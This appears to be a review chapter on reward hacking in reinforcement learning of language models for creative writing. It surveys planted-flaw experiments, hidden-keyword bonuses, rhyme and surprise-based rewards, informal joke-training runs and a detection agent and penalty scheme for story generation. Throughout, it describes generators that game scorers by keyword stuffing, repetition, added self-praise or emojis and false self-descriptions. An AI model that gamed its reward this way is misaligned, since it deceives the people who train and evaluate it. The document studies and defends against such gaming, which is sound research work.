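An ordinary training run has no clean score for comparison, so CHERRL builds a detection agent that is given only what an engineer would have: the training step, the prompt, the rubric, the answer and the proxy score. The agent is a language model with tools for reading answers, counting features, running its own code and keeping track of its hypotheses. It typically compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed ("more answers end with 'feel free'"), counts that feature at several steps and then looks more closely at the steps where the count rises.

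The best version of the agent was off by an average of 20 steps in dating the six onsets. Most of the error came from the format run, where it was 82 steps late but still within the range given by the different thresholds. On the other five runs, its average error was under eight steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on its underlying model. Two simpler monitors read three examples at each of 16 fixed steps and could not compare steps as they went. Each raised no alert in three of the six runs, and giving one of them the proxy score did not help.

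Claude Code's 33-step result came from the same language model as the best detection agent's, so the difference is probably due to the tools and procedure. The detection agent had an advantage because its tools include checks for known kinds of gaming.

The agent was less reliable at naming the flaw than at dating it. It recognised the "empower" stuffing without being told the word, but misdescribed the tone bonus as padding with commentary. More importantly, all six test runs contained gaming. The comparison leaves out the two runs without gaming, which would have given some idea of how often the agent raises false alarms, a major concern for an engineer who has to investigate every alert.

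### Flaws that a scorer learns from its data

An earlier paper, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022), identifies three ways that training data can lead a learned scorer to reward bad text. People may mislabel a certain kind of example. The labels may be right, but a feature that doesn't affect quality may happen to be common in the good examples. Or the data may contain no examples of a certain kind, which makes the scorer's behaviour on them unpredictable.

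To plant each flaw separately, the researchers used Sudoku, where a program can check whether an answer is right. The generator received the first part of a Sudoku grid as a string of numbers and had to write the rest. For the first flaw, the researchers labelled a million grids as valid or invalid, but deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid. Those 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The resulting scorer was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

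The second flaw came from data in which almost every invalid grid had a repeated number among its last nine, so the scorer learned to look for repeats. The generator learned to avoid them, but 92.8% of its repeat-free answers early in training were wrong. The third flaw came from data in which every grid ended in 1. The scorer accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, and 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. It still scored 96.5% on the test because the test grids also ended in 1.

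Pang and colleagues also found natural examples of the second and third flaws in translation and summarising. The second flaw led the generator to overuse set phrases. They trained a scorer on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, then used it to grade each token the generator wrote. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error, and during the generator's training the share of translations with an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. In other runs, the generator overused "conduct" or "in accordance with". In one translation, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about a virus. "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the scorer's data, but experts had marked about 95% of its uses as correct.

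In a talk about the paper, Pang and colleagues compare removing such a feature to whack-a-mole. They suspect that a generator that could no longer use "conduct" would switch to another word, perhaps a less noticeable one. They didn't test this directly, but different runs settled on different phrases, which supports the idea.

The third flaw led to repetition. BLEURT is a learned score for translations, and its training data contained almost no repetitive text. Repeats made up more than 40% of the three-word sequences in only 58 of 247,157 translations. When the researchers trained a German-to-English generator on BLEURT, its long translations became more repetitive as their scores rose. BLEURT gave the very repetitive ones an average of 42.7 and the least repetitive ones 42.3, so the main problem was that it didn't penalize repetition. A larger KL penalty did not fix this. The incentive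 was weaker than a bonus for every "tears", but it still led to sentences that ended by repeating "and then, you know" several times.

In summarization, the same kind of gap in the data led to very short text instead of padding. The scorer checked whether a summary was faithful to several articles, and it had learned from no summary shorter than seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two tokens, so they contained almost no statements and therefore no false ones.

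### Hidden keywords

The word bonuses in CHERRL didn't establish how common a word must be before a generator finds it. Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure, tested this with a single planted word. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the score is a weighted average of a visible part, based on rules in the prompt, and a hidden part:

$$S=(1-w)\,S_{\text{visible}}+w\,S_{\text{hidden}}$$

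The hidden part is 1 if the text contains the keyword and 0 if it doesn't, and the prompt never mentions it. Nearly all the runs used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and lasted 100 steps of 128 texts each.

In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different keyword in each run. The company measured how often each keyword appeared before training and how many training steps it took for the keyword to appear in half of the stories.

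| Keyword | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

More common words clearly spread sooner. The company also concludes that rarity never makes a word safe, because a rare keyword takes longer to spread but still spreads. However, the rarest word it tested appeared in about one story in 640, so at that rate it would turn up about 20 times in 12,800 stories even if training had no effect. The experiment therefore didn't test a word too rare to turn up at all. The six percentages also match counts of 535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 out of 640 stories. If they come from those counts, the rate for "Tuesday" is based on a single story, and the order of the three rarest words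 could easily be wrong.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, propose a better predictor than the base rate alone. They trained small models on a puzzle and counted the groups of attempts in which a rare action could be expected to win. With about 35 such groups, a model had an even chance of learning the action. The threshold varied with learning rate and model size, so the number doesn't carry over to stories. The principle probably does, because a longer run or a larger batch gives a rare word more chances to be rewarded.

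The other factor was how much the generator could still improve at the visible task. In these runs, the keyword was "silver" and the visible task was to follow rules for a short text, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas.

| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half of the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every check passes | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
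| 1 if any check passes | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Between 0.67 and 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Between 0.72 and 0.9 | 77 |

The generator found the keyword sooner when the visible task was either too hard or already solved. This fits how GRPO and similar methods work, since they reinforce the texts that score higher than others in their group. If every text in a group has the same visible score, only the presence of "silver" determines which ones are reinforced. If the visible scores differ, a good text without "silver" can still outscore one with it. By the same reasoning, if a judge gave nearly every competent haiku 8 out of 10, very small biases would determine the ranking.

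An attempted fix backfired, and the company thinks the reason was the same. The company added a visible rule against the letter "v", which is in "silver". Many other words also contain "v", so the rule limited how high the visible score could go, and the generator began using the keyword instead.

Oddly, the model's use of "silver" surged earlier when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours, at step 41 compared with step 64 without the warning. In a model three times larger, the surge came at step 53 with the warning and step 66 without it. The company suggests that small models respond to the topic of metals more than to the "do not". However, a message permitting the model to optimise for scoring patterns sped up gaming in the smaller model and prevented it for all 100 steps in the larger one. The company reports only one result per condition, and this reversal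 suggests that some of these differences are noise.

Rewarding a word can also change the rest of the story. When the keyword was "Tuesday", the share of stories with "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share with "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect interprets this as a shift from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. "Copper" caused almost no such change, presumably because a forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. Counting only the keyword would therefore underestimate the effect of "Tuesday".

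In the same post, Prime Intellect also launches a programme offering free credits for similar experiments on its own service, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that small, cheap models are the right place to study gaming. However, it released the environment and says that one run cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes, so others can check the results cheaply.

### Planted and natural flaws

A planted bonus is simpler than most natural flaws, and often larger. CHERRL's bonus is worth half of the clean score's range, while the human label in the experiment by Rospocher and colleagues raised a story's rating for beauty by only 7% of the range. The smallest bonus in CHERRL's tests was 0.3, so the tests don't show how long a generator would take to find a bias as small as the label's. Natural biases can also overlap. A judge that gives higher scores for long answers, rare words and confident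 claims might reward the same sentence for all three, and no second score would show how much each contributed.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts, before training, which of a real judge's natural flaws a generator will exploit first. It finds that exposure to a flaw is a better predictor than the judge's accuracy or false-positive rate alone. This agrees with the keyword experiments, where training could reinforce a word only after it had appeared.

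None of the experiments planted a reward for prompt echoing. The closest case is CHERRL's self-praise on VerInstruct, where some answers ended with a statement that they followed the instructions. Except for the forest stories, the tasks also have little to do with literature, and the company reports no measure of those stories' quality. Readers might well have preferred some of the adventure stories, even with "Tuesday" in them.

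## Training runs on poems, lyrics and jokes

In the runs below, the designers chose scores that they hoped would lead to better poems, lyrics or jokes, and any flaws in those scores were unintended. There is no clean score to compare with the proxy, so the best option is to ask what the scorer could have rewarded, what the texts turned into, and whether readers liked them. Published papers cover quatrains, rap lyrics and cartoon captions. Most of the evidence on jokes comes from informal online posts, in which one person typically ran the training once and judged the results alone.

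### Chinese quatrains

In *Automatic Poetry Generation with Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, Yi, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained generators to write a four-line Chinese poem from one to four keywords. They built one reward for each of the criteria that human judges of poetry usually apply.

The *fluency* reward uses $P(L)$, the probability that a language model gives to a line, and compares it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for lines in human poems:

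$$r(L)=\max\big(|P(L)-\mu|-0.5\,\sigma,\ 0\big),\qquad R_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-r(L_i)}$$

A line gets the full mark of 1 if its probability is within half a standard deviation of the mean. Less probable lines lose points, and more probable ones do too, because Yi and colleagues didn't want to reward stock phrases.

The *coherence* reward is higher when the earlier lines make the next line more probable than it would be by itself:

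$$R_2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\big[\log P(L_i\mid L_1,\dots,L_{i-1})-\lambda\log P(L_i)\big]$$

The *meaningfulness* reward is the most open to keyword stuffing. It relies on TF-IDF, a measure from document search that multiplies how often a word occurs in a text by a factor that grows as fewer other texts contain it:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d)=\text{tf}(w,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

If 2,000 of 10,000 poems mention the moon and ten mention a mosquito, the second factor is 1.6 for "moon" and 6.9 for "mosquito". The reward therefore favours rare words whether or not they suit the poem. Yi and colleagues chose it because their untrained generator overused empty expressions such as *bu zhi* ("don't know"), *he chu* ("where") and *wu ren* ("no one"), and because human poems had clearly higher TF-IDF values. Since the exact values varied too much during training, they trained a small network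 to estimate each line's average value and averaged its estimates over the poem.

The *overall quality* reward comes from a classifier that sorts poems into computer-written (1), ordinary human (2) and masterpiece (3):

$$R_4=\sum_{k=1}^{3}k\cdot P(k\mid\text{poem})$$

If the classifier gives these classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the poem scores 2.1. The total reward is a weighted sum of fluency (0.25), coherence (0.31), meaningfulness (0.14) and overall quality (0.30).

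None of the four rewards depends on the keywords, so they neither reward a poem for echoing the request nor penalise it for ignoring the request. Training on the reward alone with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, was unstable, and the generator could end up ignoring the requested topics entirely. To prevent this, Yi and colleagues gave 30% of the training objective to imitating human poems and also used human poems as rewarded examples in the reinforcement learning. They trained two generators side by side and used whichever was doing better to shift the other towards its poems.

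They then recruited 12 experts on Chinese poetry to rate 320 poems, a quarter of them by human poets. Each poem received three ratings on each of four criteria. The experts rated the trained generator well above the untrained one on all four. The table shows the share of the gap between the untrained generator and human poets that training closed, as measured by the automatic rewards and by the experts.

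| Criterion | Gap closed, automatic reward | Gap closed, expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 12% | 90% |
| Coherence | 14% | 78% |
| Meaningfulness | 90% | 69% |
| Overall quality | 35% | 73% |

Meaningfulness had the smallest weight, yet it is the only criterion on which the automatic reward improved more than the experts' ratings. This would be expected if rare words are easier to produce than meaning. But the experts' average rating for meaning still rose from 2.63 to 3.68 out of 5, so the rare words did not make the poems worse.

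The paper reports no gaming, and its measures of repetition mostly support this. The share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.126 to 0.181, compared with 0.218 in human poems. The average overlap between pairs of generated poems fell by more than two thirds, although it was still about eleven times that of human poems. Training included no explicit penalty for repeated words. The fluency reward may have discouraged some repetition, since a loop tends to become very probable under a language model, and the imitation loss probably discouraged the rest. The experts were not asked whether the poems fitted the keywords, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the generator still neglected some requests.

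### Rhyme as a reward

Yi and colleagues didn't reward rhyme. Rhyme seems easier to score than meaning because a program can compare sounds, but rewarding it can encourage the simplest kind of repetition, rhyming a word with itself.

In *Generate and Revise*, the agent that edits a poem chooses only which word to replace next. A separate language model, trained on about 684,000 English quatrains, supplies the new word. The agent receives +1 if the poem now matches the requested rhyme scheme and −1 if it doesn't, and it has at most 30 attempts. Training uses PPO, which limits how much each update can change the agent.

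The paper states no rule against repeating a rhyme word, but its design makes the reward hard to game. The agent can't insert a word of its choice, gets no reward for extra rhymes once the scheme fits, and loses a point for every unnecessary change. It also learned little on fresh drafts, where its average total reward rose from −14.8 to −12.4 on a scale from −30 for complete failure to 1 for immediate success.

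Meeting the rhyme scheme could make a line worse. In one published example, the revision changes the ending "and life is drear" to "and life is drear today" to rhyme with "away" and "decay". In another, "the people's brood" becomes "the people's way", which rhymes with "play" but means very little. The researchers chose not to use human judges because the reward measures rhyme directly, so nobody checked how the revisions affected the rest of the poem.

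Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) expected repetition and designed a penalty for it in *Constructing a Japanese Rap Lyric Generation Model with GRPO*. Their three-billion-parameter Japanese language model writes two lines on a given theme. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 36,766 artificial pairs of rhyming lines, chosen so that the endings were written differently.

To score a rhyme, a program works out the pronunciation, discards the consonants except for a final *n* sound, and compares the last five sounds of each line. The score is

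$$r_{\text{rhyme}}=1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d$ is the cost of turning one sequence into the other. Mismatches near the end cost more, and similar vowels cost less than dissimilar ones. The penalty compares the sets of written characters, $A_1$ and $A_2$, among the last five characters of each line:

$$r_{\text{penalty}}=-\frac{|A_1\cap A_2|}{|A_1\cup A_2|}$$

Both have a weight of 4, while four checks on format and length have a weight of 1 each. Two identical endings therefore earn 4 points for the rhyme and lose 4 for the repetition. Even a weak rhyme does better than that. One in the paper, about irises, has a rhyme score of 0.224 and no shared characters, so it earns 0.9. (The penalty would hit a deliberate refrain just as hard.)

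However, the penalty only compares how the two endings are spelled, not how they sound, and it ignores repetition within a line. Japanese allows the word *bigaku* ("aesthetics") to be written as either 美学 or びがく, which have no characters in common, so a generator could rhyme the word with itself without being penalized. Ogawa and Kawahara don't report that theirs did this, but it did repeat itself within lines. At higher learning rates, the total reward sometimes rose for a while, and then the generator collapsed into repetitive output that had little to do with the theme. For the theme "burn", it wrote a first line ending in "yorutobuyoru" and a second line that ended with "toku" five times in a row.

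If the pronunciation program read those letters as they are spelled, both lines would end in the vowels u-o-u-o-u, a perfect rhyme. The spelling penalty would subtract only 1.3 points, and the length checks would pass. With the right format, the output would score 6.7 out of a possible 8. The collapse therefore looks like gaming, but it may partly be ordinary training instability. Training used a very small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), and the reward did not check that the lyrics were real words. Scoring the collapsed outputs would help distinguish the two explanations.

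Because of the collapse, the researchers picked an early version whose outputs were still varied, from step 117 at the lowest learning rate, instead of simply choosing the one with the highest reward. Three people in their twenties who regularly listen to Japanese rap then rated lyrics on 100 themes. The share of outputs with an average rating of at least 3 out of 5 rose from 47% to 64% for low repetition and from 9% to 22% for unpredictable rhymes. But the average rating for rhyme length hardly changed (2.39 to 2.38), and the number of collapsed outputs rose from 2 to 17.

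Raters were instructed to give collapsed outputs the lowest rating. If all of those outputs received it, the rest averaged 2.66 for rhyme length after training, compared with 2.42 before, and 3.50 for low repetition, compared with 3.00. Training therefore seems to have improved most of the lyrics and ruined a sixth of them. The penalty probably worked as intended, since the remaining lyrics had less repetition in their rhymes. The ratings covered only rhyme, so they don't show whether the lyrics were good or fitted the theme.

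Generators can also learn to substitute length for sound effects when no reward is involved. Wöckener, Haider and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end style-conditioned poetry generation*, trained a small model to imitate quatrains labelled with the amount of alliteration they contained. When they requested more alliteration, the poems contained more only because they were longer, and the amount per word stayed about the same. The model had learned a correlation from its examples, where longer stanzas contain more alliteration by chance. This isn't gaming, because training never rewarded a high count. But a designer who rewarded the raw count would give such a model a reason to write even longer poems, so dividing the count by the number of words would be safer.

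### Poems and captions scored by surprise

Scores based on rhyme say nothing about whether a text is original or answers the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, designed a score called CoVO to measure both. For a request $x$ and a text $y$, it is

$$s=\lambda_v\log p(x\mid y)-\lambda_o\log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term, *value*, is high if a language model could guess the request from the text. The second, *originality*, is high if the text is an improbable response to the request. The value term rewards prompt echoing, because a model can guess "a melancholic haiku about rain" much more easily from a poem that contains those words than from one about a dry umbrella. The originality term discourages echoing, because a copy of the request is often a predictable response.

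If the two weights are equal, something odd happens. By Bayes' rule, $p(x\mid y)/p(y\mid x)=p(x)/p(y)$, so with both weights at 1

$$s=\log p(x)-\log p(y)$$

The request is fixed, so the first part is constant and the score rewards texts that are improbable in general. The practical version adjusts for length and compares each token with the most probable alternative, so the terms don't cancel exactly. The weights still seem to need care, since a string of random words is also improbable.

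Franceschelli and Musolesi used the score as the reward in GRPO, with a KL penalty, to train a generator of short poems in a given tone and style. They report gains in novelty and quality after relatively few training steps. The trained generator also reproduced fewer famous lines from its training data and followed metrical constraints more closely. They report no gaming, which the short training, the KL penalty and the tension between the two terms may all have helped prevent. They leave the comparison with human judgement to future work, so the evidence that the poems improved comes from automatic measures.

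*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis by Lange (2026), tested the same score on humour, with human readers. Lange trained a generator to write captions for cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest. He first fine-tuned it on the best-rated tenth of human captions for 140 cartoons. He then used GRPO to train several versions with different rewards: CoVO, either of its terms, a reward model for funniness, or a mixture.

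One version tested echoing directly, because its only reward was how easily a model could recover the description of the cartoon from the caption. A caption that restated the description should have scored very well. Yet this version's average value score was −2.365, compared with −2.367 before reinforcement learning and −2.37 for human captions. Lange found that training had barely changed the generators. Even the two versions whose captions differed most, one of which had received no reinforcement learning, wrote identical captions about two thirds of the time. Rewarding echoing therefore doesn't always produce it, but a longer or stronger run might still have led to it.

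The funniness scorer picked the caption that people had rated higher in 65% of pairs for the same cartoon, where guessing would give 50%. One cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back, and people preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists" to "I prefer it to the spray." The scorer rated the second much higher, though it is a generic joke about skin treatments. It had also learned to mark down captions containing an @ sign, which is usually part of an author's tag. When Lange removed the sign and everything after it, 70.5% of these captions got a higher score.

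According to this scorer, the generated captions beat human ones about 60% of the time. But in a study with 46 participants and 920 rankings, people strongly preferred the human captions and didn't rate the captions from GRPO above those from the fine-tuned baseline. The baseline had the same inflated win rate, so most of the disagreement existed before reinforcement learning and comes from a flaw in the scorer rather than gaming. Some reward settings did lead to degenerate text, which Lange describes as reward hacking.

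In a second task, the generator had to make a news headline funny by changing one word. After GRPO, it used nearly the same set of replacement words as before but chose fewer of them most of the time. Like "galactic" in the stories by Baldo and colleagues, this repetition is visible only when several texts are compared.

The clearest case of copying a label to satisfy a scorer comes from image generation. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on requests for a certain number of animals, using rewards from a model that reads both images and text. The generator began to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image shows eight turtles under misspelt lettering that loosely resembles "six turtles". Researchers call this a typographic attack. It works because the scorer treats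 writing in the image as evidence of what the image shows. A style label in a poem's title might influence an LLM judge in much the same way, but the problem is easier to diagnose in a picture because the animals can be counted.

### Informal experiments with jokes

An informal experiment from 2025 used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes, with GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, scoring them. Under the first scoring prompt, GPT-4.1 rated each joke only on how funny it was, from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-8B kept reciting classic jokes. The scores may well have been fair, because classic jokes became classics by being funny, but the prompt didn't require the jokes to be new.

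The experimenter then gave the judge a detailed rubric that included originality. The reward rose steadily, the jokes became absurd, and the generator began adding "bonus jokes" to the end of its outputs. One output with a bonus joke about a tiny alien spaceship scored 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality, which the experimenter thought was far too generous. A bonus joke resembles padding, but it may also give the judge something else to credit. The removal test would show how much it contributed to the score.

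In a third prompt, the experimenter asked the judge for a single humour rating and told it to consider originality. The reward rose again, although no joke received more than 9 out of 10. Two of the highest-scoring jokes were about the devil cheating people. The experimenter then restarted training from an earlier version of the generator and got jokes that were absurd and vaguely profound, despite having asked for neither quality in the prompt.

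The evidence that the jokes were bad is mostly the experimenter's taste, though several readers of the post agreed that they were. The judge's ratings also depended heavily on its instructions. One reader asked another model, Claude, to rate a joke from the experiment, and it gave the joke 6 out of 10. After the reader told it to expect many jokes, some good and some bad, and to be completely honest, it gave the joke 3 and explained fairly accurately what was wrong with it. Someone else who tried a similar prompt still got a 7.

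A related run reversed the goal and rewarded the *least* funny joke. With Phi-4-reasoning as the generator, the winning output asks why the coffee bean failed at prom and answers with a long string of repeated, meaningless syllables. An explanation after the joke describes it as having a predictable structure and a stale punchline that people have used millions of times. The explanation also mentions "Knock, knock" and "To get to the other side", neither of which appears in the joke. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the output 10 out of 10 for unfunniness.

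The output combines repetition with self-assessment text, but the repetition may not be gaming. Meaningless syllables are not funny, so they arguably meet the request, although a person who asks for the least funny joke probably wants something recognisable as a joke. The false explanation is more suspicious. If the judge gave 10 because of the syllables, the explanation made no difference. If it gave 10 because the explanation described the joke as stale, the generator raised its score by describing a text it hadn't written. The removal test would also show which of these happened. Given the same task, Qwen3-8B wrote a short joke about a dog and added a note that nobody would laugh. The person running the experiment found the dog joke funnier than the jokes from the original experiment.

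The best example of keyword stuffing here comes from another informal run, which trained o4-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to write jokes of up to 280 characters about a given topic. The reward multiplied a humour score by a relevance score, with a penalty for running over 270 characters. The relevance prompt gave high marks to jokes that couldn't easily be adapted to another topic. Given "machine ethics frameworks", the generator echoed the prompt by writing that it had grafted "every machine ethics framework" onto an AI. It then packed in theme words by listing six frameworks, from Asimov's Laws to the MIT Moral Machine, before a tribunal indicted the narrator and the AI unionised the toaster.

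Multiplying the relevance and humour scores was meant to stop a joke from succeeding on relevance alone. Suppose both scores run from 1 to 10 and a joke gets 4 for each, for a reward of 16. Raising relevance to 10 with a list of technical terms increases the reward to 40, even if the joke is no funnier. Each further point of humour would then add 10 to the reward. This is a strong incentive to be funny, but only if the generator can find a funnier joke, which is much harder than finding a list of terms.

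The experimenter also suspected that the relevance score explained the lists. However, the reward rose only a little over the run, which covered 300 similar topics. The post also includes no comparison with what o4-mini wrote before training, so some of the stuffing may have been there already. The recurrence test does suggest a shared template, since a joke on "AI rights and moral status" also featured a tribunal, an indicted toaster and unionised appliances.

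In a larger project, a developer trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, on jokes. The developer first fine-tuned it on 48,000 examples of online humour and then used reinforcement learning with seven rubric items. One item was whether the response used specific names instead of generic terms, and another was whether it committed to a single premise and built on it. A smaller language model graded each item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the grades.

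After a few hundred steps, the generator was ending every sentence with laughing emojis. The developer concluded that emojis raised the judge's scores and added an eighth item to the rubric, which gave an automatic zero for signs of laughter, hedging or commentary on the joke. These emojis were a very short form of self-assessment text, because they label the preceding text as funny. None of the original seven items required emojis, so the developer could not have found the flaw by reading the rubric.

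The item about specific names more obviously encourages keyword stuffing. Many of the published jokes name people, companies or products, but the names were usually already in the prompts. The developer also selected the samples and had no held-out measure, so the samples can't show whether names became more common than the jokes needed. An abandoned part of the project gives reason for concern. The developer had asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to write funny and unfunny versions of the same material as training pairs. The "funny" versions were long, manic and full of references, while the "unfunny" ones were often closer to real deadpan humour. A reward model trained on those pairs would have learned to prefer the references.

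## Training runs on short stories

Most of the joke experiments had no held-out measure, so the evidence that the writing got worse was largely one person's taste. Three studies of longer texts had held-out measures, but each also tested a remedy its researchers had designed. A remedy looks better if the run without it goes badly, so the comparison runs deserve as much scrutiny as the remedies.

### Stories trained on readers' votes

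Baldo and colleagues trained a story generator with the reward model from LitBench, which Fein and colleagues built from Reddit users' votes. The generator was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that its developer had already post-trained. At each of 200 steps, it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, for a total of 102,400 stories.

The held-out measure was a public benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3. The generator writes three stories for each of 32 prompts, and an LLM judge (GLM 5.2 in this study) scores every story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria are faults, so their scores count in reverse. The benchmark score is the average, rescaled to 0 to 100.

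The reward model's score kept rising during training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by the last step, when nearly every story contained "galactic". The word spread much as "empower" and "Tuesday" did in the experiments with planted bonuses, although no one had planted a bonus for "galactic".

The generator also writes out some reasoning before each story. The reward model isn't given this reasoning, but during training the share that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. GRPO normally reinforces the reasoning together with the story, so reasoning that tends to precede high-scoring stories becomes more common. Naming the forum may have led to stories in the style its voters like, but the researchers don't report whether stories that followed such reasoning scored higher.

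The benchmark's judge grades each story separately, so it can't mark a story down because 95 others share its galactic setting. The fall in the benchmark score must come from something in the individual stories. Perhaps the theme didn't suit the prompts, or perhaps the stories had faults unrelated to the theme. The repeated setting would be a problem even if the score hadn't fallen, because someone who asks for ten stories probably doesn't want all ten to be about galactic empires.

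A single galactic story isn't necessarily worse than the story it replaced. The word "galactic" fits easily in a story about an alien embassy, but probably not in one about a widow's vegetable garden. The forum's voters may like space stories. In that case the reward model would have learned something true about their votes, and the text generator would be gaming the score by applying that preference to requests where it doesn't belong. To test this, one could replace "galactic" with a plainer adjective and score the stories again. If the scores barely changed, the reward model would be rewarding a kind of plot rather than the word.

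### Penalties that change during training

The remedy that Baldo and colleagues tested is called Dynalize. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads a sample of 32 recent stories, each marked as scoring above or below its group's average, and looks for faults in the high-scoring ones. Each time, it can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new story against the whole list. The reward for a story at step $t$ becomes

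$$R_t=r-\lambda\,n_t$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ is the number of faults on the current list that the smaller model finds in the story. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a story with three of the listed faults loses 1.5 points. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled stories triggers it.

The timing of a penalty matters because GRPO compares each story with its group. If four of the 16 stories in a group have a fault and each loses half a point for it, the group's average falls by 0.125. The advantage of those four stories therefore drops by 0.375, while that of the other twelve rises by 0.125. If all 16 stories have the fault, the average also falls by half a point, and no advantage changes. A penalty on "galactic" would therefore have done almost nothing by the end of the unpenalised run, because hardly any stories without the word were left to reinforce.

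GLM 5.2 wrote fifteen different penalties during the story run. The table describes six of them.

| Penalty | Step at which it was added | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-profound dialogue | 10 | Dramatic lines that contradict each other or go in circles |
| Garbled fragments | 15 | Stray foreign characters or malformed words in mid-sentence |
| Length with plot repetition | 30 | A string of villains or confrontations that all make the same point |
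| Cosmic power creep | 40 | Stakes that grow to planetary or metaphysical size without any basis in the prompt |
| Prompt line as refrain | 90 | A phrase from the prompt that returns word for word several times |
| Spurious documents | 175 | System logs, ledger pages or classified files set into the prose |

The refrain penalty covers a combination of prompt echoing and repetition, though nobody had deliberately added a reward for either. The plot-repetition penalty describes the kind of repetition that an n-gram count misses. One example given for cosmic power creep is a sheep that turns out to be holding a continent together.

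Length was among the first faults on the list, and GLM 5.2 had to add another penalty for it at step 45. This is a little surprising, because Fein and colleagues had balanced their data so that longer and shorter stories won equally often. That balance may not extend to stories far longer than those people had voted on. The length penalties describe texts of more than 2,000 or 2,500 words that continue through several epilogues.

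The penalties are based on guesses about which faults raise the reward model's scores, because a fault can appear in high-scoring stories without having raised their scores. Garbled characters, for example, may have had no effect. The removal test would settle this easily, since the researchers could delete a refrain or repair a garbled sentence and run the reward model again, but they report no such test.

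Some of the penalties would also apply to good fiction. *Dracula* includes a ship's log, and Beckett's characters have circular conversations. The wording is meant to exclude such cases, for instance by penalising inserted documents only when they pad the story without advancing the plot, but a fairly small model has to judge this for every story. The half-point penalty is also mild, so a penalised story can still outscore others if the reward model rates it highly enough.

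The instructions to GLM 5.2 also limit what it can catch, because every penalty has to describe a fault that a judge can recognise from one text alone. A theme shared across texts can't be recognised that way. None of the fifteen penalties mentions "galactic", and the closest is the one on cosmic power creep.

The best evidence that a penalty can stop a specific habit comes from the team's other task, in which the generator writes a counsellor's replies. With Dynalize, more and more replies at first opened with "Okay", just as they had without penalties. The increase stopped when a penalty that explicitly covered "Okay" was added. The two runs had behaved alike until then, so it is hard to attribute the change to anything else.

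For the stories as a whole, the evidence is the benchmark score:

| Training | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 | Final score | Average reward-model score over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The run with penalties finished 5.7 points higher. It also fell from its peak, but by only 1.6 points. Stopping the unpenalised run at its best point would have recovered 4.1 of the 5.7 points without any penalties. But once a designer uses the benchmark to decide when to stop, it is no longer a held-out measure, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

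GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the benchmark. If it marks down sentimental epilogues more than other graders would, for example, the penalties would train them out of the stories, and the benchmark would then give those stories higher scores. The team checked for this problem in counselling by having two other models grade the same conversations, and both sets of grades also showed that the penalties helped. The team did not do this check for the stories. The decline in the unpenalised run is more trustworthy, because GLM 5.2 had no part in its training.

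The reward model and the benchmark give opposite rankings of the two runs. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between rewards of 12.19 and 10.93 predicts that readers would choose a story from the unpenalised run about 78% of the time. The benchmark is probably more accurate, because training had pushed the stories towards features that the reward model overrates. But Baldo and colleagues report no human ratings, so the evidence that the stories got worse comes from one language model's grades.

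### Retraining the reward model

Another possible repair is to use the list of discovered faults to correct the reward model, then start training again. The same team tried this only in counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that had no listed fault with replies to the same conversation that had at least one, and added these roughly 15,000 new comparisons to the original set of about 30,000.

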